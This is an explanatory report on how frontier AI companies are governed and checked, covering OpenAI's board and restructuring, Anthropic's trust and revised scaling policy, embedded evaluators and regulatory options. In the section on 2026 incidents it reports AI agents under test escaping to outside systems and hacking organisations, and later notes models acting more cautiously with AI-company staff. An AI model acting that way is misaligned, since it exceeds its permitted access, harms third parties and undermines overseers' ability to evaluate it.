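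Another explanation for the board's defeat is that the directors asked staff and investors to accept a drastic decision with almost no evidence. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's behaviour had not required his removal. Perhaps the staff corrected a mistake, and a board with a stronger case would have prevailed. Still, future directors know that firing the chief executive can nearly destroy the company, so they have a reason to hesitate even when their case is good.

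### What two attorneys general secured

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The company announced its first plan in December 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the change, the plan would have created an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's charity would have become a separate body with no explicit role in AI safety.

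OpenAI could not restructure entirely on its own authority, because state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review lasting more than a year. OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the non-profit's control, and in October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed a revised plan to proceed on conditions. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

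The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the current lines of authority at OpenAI. The company's directors supervise the chief executive. Only the foundation's board can appoint those directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders own most of the company, but the company needs the foundation's consent to issue new stock that carries a vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

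The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The attorney general cannot veto releases, but he must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. A dispute over the agreement would go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

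These conditions are much stronger than the 2018 charter because OpenAI cannot drop them without someone else's consent. But they have two weaknesses. The foundation's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry its power. And the agreement requires only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. If the other directors serve on both, they are mostly supervising themselves. The agreement addresses this with annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

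Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a fair criticism of its record, though a committee that can block a release may influence decisions without using that power. In 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI pressed California to re-examine OpenAI. According to ArcaMax, the coalition complained that Altman and other current or former OpenAI leaders held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition, asked the state to check, before OpenAI sold shares to the public, whether the foundation was independent enough.

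None of the conditions deals directly with the employees' threat to leave, which defeated the board in 2023. Employees could repeat that threat if the foundation dismissed the chief executive or stopped a valuable product.

### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. Two years later it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic for their own benefit and choose their successors after consulting the company. A special class of stock allows them to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, and entitles them to notice of some major decisions. They do not run the company or approve its models, so they can change what it does only through their power over who sits on the board.

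A large enough majority of shareholders can change the powers of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a way to correct an experimental arrangement that might go wrong. It also means that investors, if nearly united, could remove the powers meant to check them. No publicly known conflict has tested the trust the way the events of November 2023 tested OpenAI's board.

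Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause if a model became capable of certain kinds of harm before the required safeguards were ready. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched precautions to the estimated danger, as biologists had done after Asilomar. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

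Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped development alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar rules and governments to make them binding, but this had happened less than it wanted. It also thought some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined state, might be beyond any single company.

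Critics replied that the pledge mattered most when it was hardest to keep, and that competition made it hard to keep. If every company may continue because another is close behind, none ever has to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would achieve little and would make matters worse. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 percent, and it falls to about 7.8 percent if one company stops. In this example, a pause reduces the risk only slightly, but it does reduce it. To conclude that a pause would make matters worse, Anthropic also has to assume that its presence at the front makes the other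 four safer, through its research or its influence on policy. This may be true, but outsiders have no good way of checking it, and any company could claim the same about itself.

Anthropic's board could revise the policy after consulting the trust and did not need the trust's approval. Under the revision, Anthropic also now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and submits some of them to outsiders. METR (2026) used unpublished material from Anthropic to review the February report's section on the danger that Claude models might automate AI research. METR then issued an updated review and expected the public report to change accordingly. An outside reviewer could therefore affect what Anthropic told the public, but not whether it continued to train its models.

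### How well companies kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

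These scores measure disclosure, so they may underrate a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check is poor protection, even if the company is keeping it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that asks experts to grade companies' safety work more broadly, gave none of them a grade above C+ in December 2025.

Rost (2026) reaches a harsher verdict in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six ways of governing AI on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". The criteria come from political theory and include Pettit's non-domination. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four of the six criteria. Under these commitments, companies define the risks, run the tests and interpret the results, and people affected by their decisions cannot contest them. By contrast, Rost rated American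 regulation of medical AI devices strong on accountability and on the power to correct mistakes, partly because regulators can order a recall.

Rost made all the ratings alone and accepts that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. He also describes self-reporting as the companies' only form of accountability, but METR's reviews have made that description out of date. The failing grade for non-domination rests on Pettit's argument, so it isn't evidence that anyone has come to harm.

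### What followed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing reached computer systems outside the tests, and in some cases broke into other organisations. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. In September it stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

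The pauses were expensive, and they are the best recent evidence that the companies meant what they said about safety. But the companies themselves decided how much to stop and when to start again, whereas a regulator made those decisions after the 737 MAX crashes.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and others disclosed many of the incidents weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published new disclosure rules and said it would report incidents even when it was unsure whether they mattered.

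OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigate the most serious incident, an attack in July on the AI company Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after two more visits. They had so much material to get through that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The investigators published critical findings, so the investigation was more than public relations, but they depended on OpenAI for every extra day on site.

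California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says his legal powers to demand information from OpenAI were not enough. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company had answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had promised him regular meetings and timely information about its operations. If his account is right, he did not get the information he needed in a crisis, despite that promise.

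According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from unsafe practices. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had worked constructively with his office. California reportedly claims that OpenAI misled consumers and created a public nuisance, so the case may not settle whether the foundation's safety committee did its job. A court could impose changes on OpenAI, but only after the damage was done, and probably after years of litigation.

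### Evaluators at the next desk

On 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to slow down and proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them to check that they were slowing down. Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. They also wanted no AI company to own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.

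Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as colleagues. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal advice, and they need approval to see the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

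Those terms satisfy much of the letter. But another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it does not appear to meet the condition about other business.

OpenAI named its own assessors on the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of finished models, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

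Each assessor has different access. Apollo will be at OpenAI for four months, and the company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Employees often know what an assessor has overlooked, but if one who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

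OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, described below. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise in September, which the programme does not meet. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to let the assessors in. Both judgements seem right. A voluntary commitment can shrink without anyone openly withdrawing it, as this one did in the two months between the promise and the programme.

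Even generous access for auditors has drawbacks. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people more than documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files unaided. But auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may become reluctant to criticise their friends. Transluce also found in August that models adapted to whoever they seemed to be talking to, and were somewhat more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account might see a slightly more cautious model than a customer would.

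Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, while an evaluator such as METR can publish its findings but cannot make anyone act on them.

### Who could stop a release

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made the same point about all outside testing in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Testers can find a fault, but somebody else must have the power to make the company fix it. The main remedies differ most on who should have that power.

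| Remedy | Who chooses the checker | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Close to that of its own risk staff, with fixed exceptions | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Different for each assessor, often with approved staff only | None |
| Industry standards body (proposed) | Depends on the design | Testing before release | Possible, if members agree to obey it |
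| White House accord | The companies | Left to each company and its auditor | None |
| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, and the model itself | Yes, within the EU |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but each might go easy on the others in the hope of similar treatment.

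Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its effect so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it as a reason for admitting evaluators.

Laws can make outside checks compulsory. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Illinois has a law requiring outside audits, but an audit can stop a release only if failing it has legal consequences. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress and supported by OpenAI, would require developers to accept embedded evaluators.

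The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

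A power to stop releases would also have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, because the agents got out while companies were testing them. The European rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the market. OpenAI's safety committee formally has wider authority, since it oversees how the company develops and releases models.

### The case for self-regulation

Companies know their own models best, and they built most of the existing safety procedures before any law required them. Gadinis cites DeepMind, which consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. He also cites Microsoft, which has internally reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and, after one review, refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He argues that the European Union then copied many of the companies' procedures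 into the AI Act.

Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can change laws. This helps when a new danger appears between model releases, but Anthropic used the same freedom to drop its pledge to pause.

Gadinis's main reason for avoiding a federal regulator is political. He writes that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, who could dismiss an AI regulator at will. He still thinks an outsider must verify that companies followed their procedures, and proposes an independent board to write the standards.

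His model is accounting, whose professional associations founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. It changed because the American financial regulator would not otherwise recognise its standards. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their links to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could join. The committee kept its industry expertise, but industry no longer chose or paid the people who wrote the rules. This history also weakens his case against government, because the committee reformed only under pressure from a public regulator.

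The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer without stopping people from driving. But carmakers did not write the traffic laws, and police can check a driver's speed without the driver's permission.

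Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, objects that companies should not be the only ones to judge the risks of products they profit from, or to decide how much risk society should accept. She thinks Amodei's proposals could head off government regulation, and asks who would select the evaluators. Her objection applies even if everyone involved is honest. Some of Boeing's delegated engineers raised the right questions, but the company controlled their careers.

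### The warning from credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to rate their safety. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how this went wrong. If one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could hire another. The agencies had government approval, and many investors relied on their ratings. Any penalty would come years later and be too small to threaten an agency's survival.

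In a hypothetical example, an agency has ten clients who each pay 10 a year. If it is strict, it loses three of them to a more lenient rival and earns 700 over ten years. If it is lenient, it keeps all ten, earns 1,000 and eventually pays a fine of 50. Leniency leaves it 250 better off, and would be unprofitable only if the expected fine exceeded 300. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

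Scholl criticises a plan in which governments would license competing private auditors and AI developers would choose among them, in return for some protection from lawsuits. He expects the auditors to compete on speed and cost while meeting the minimum standard. Buyers of a building want it to be fireproof because they will be inside it, but buyers of AI may not bear most of the harm it causes, so they have less reason to insist on a strict auditor. A government could withdraw a lax auditor's licence, but it would have to notice the laxity first, which could take a long time when disasters are rare.

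The comparison applies less well to METR, a non-profit that does not depend on fees from satisfied clients. But METR needs companies to give it access, and a company that disliked its report could invite another auditor next time. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure. Another solution is to assign auditors at random, so that companies cannot choose lenient ones. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but it never took effect. Scholl points out that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

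Random assignment works best when there are many auditors to choose from, but few people are qualified to examine the most advanced models. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its experience at one may help it at the other, but a danger its methods miss could go undetected at both.
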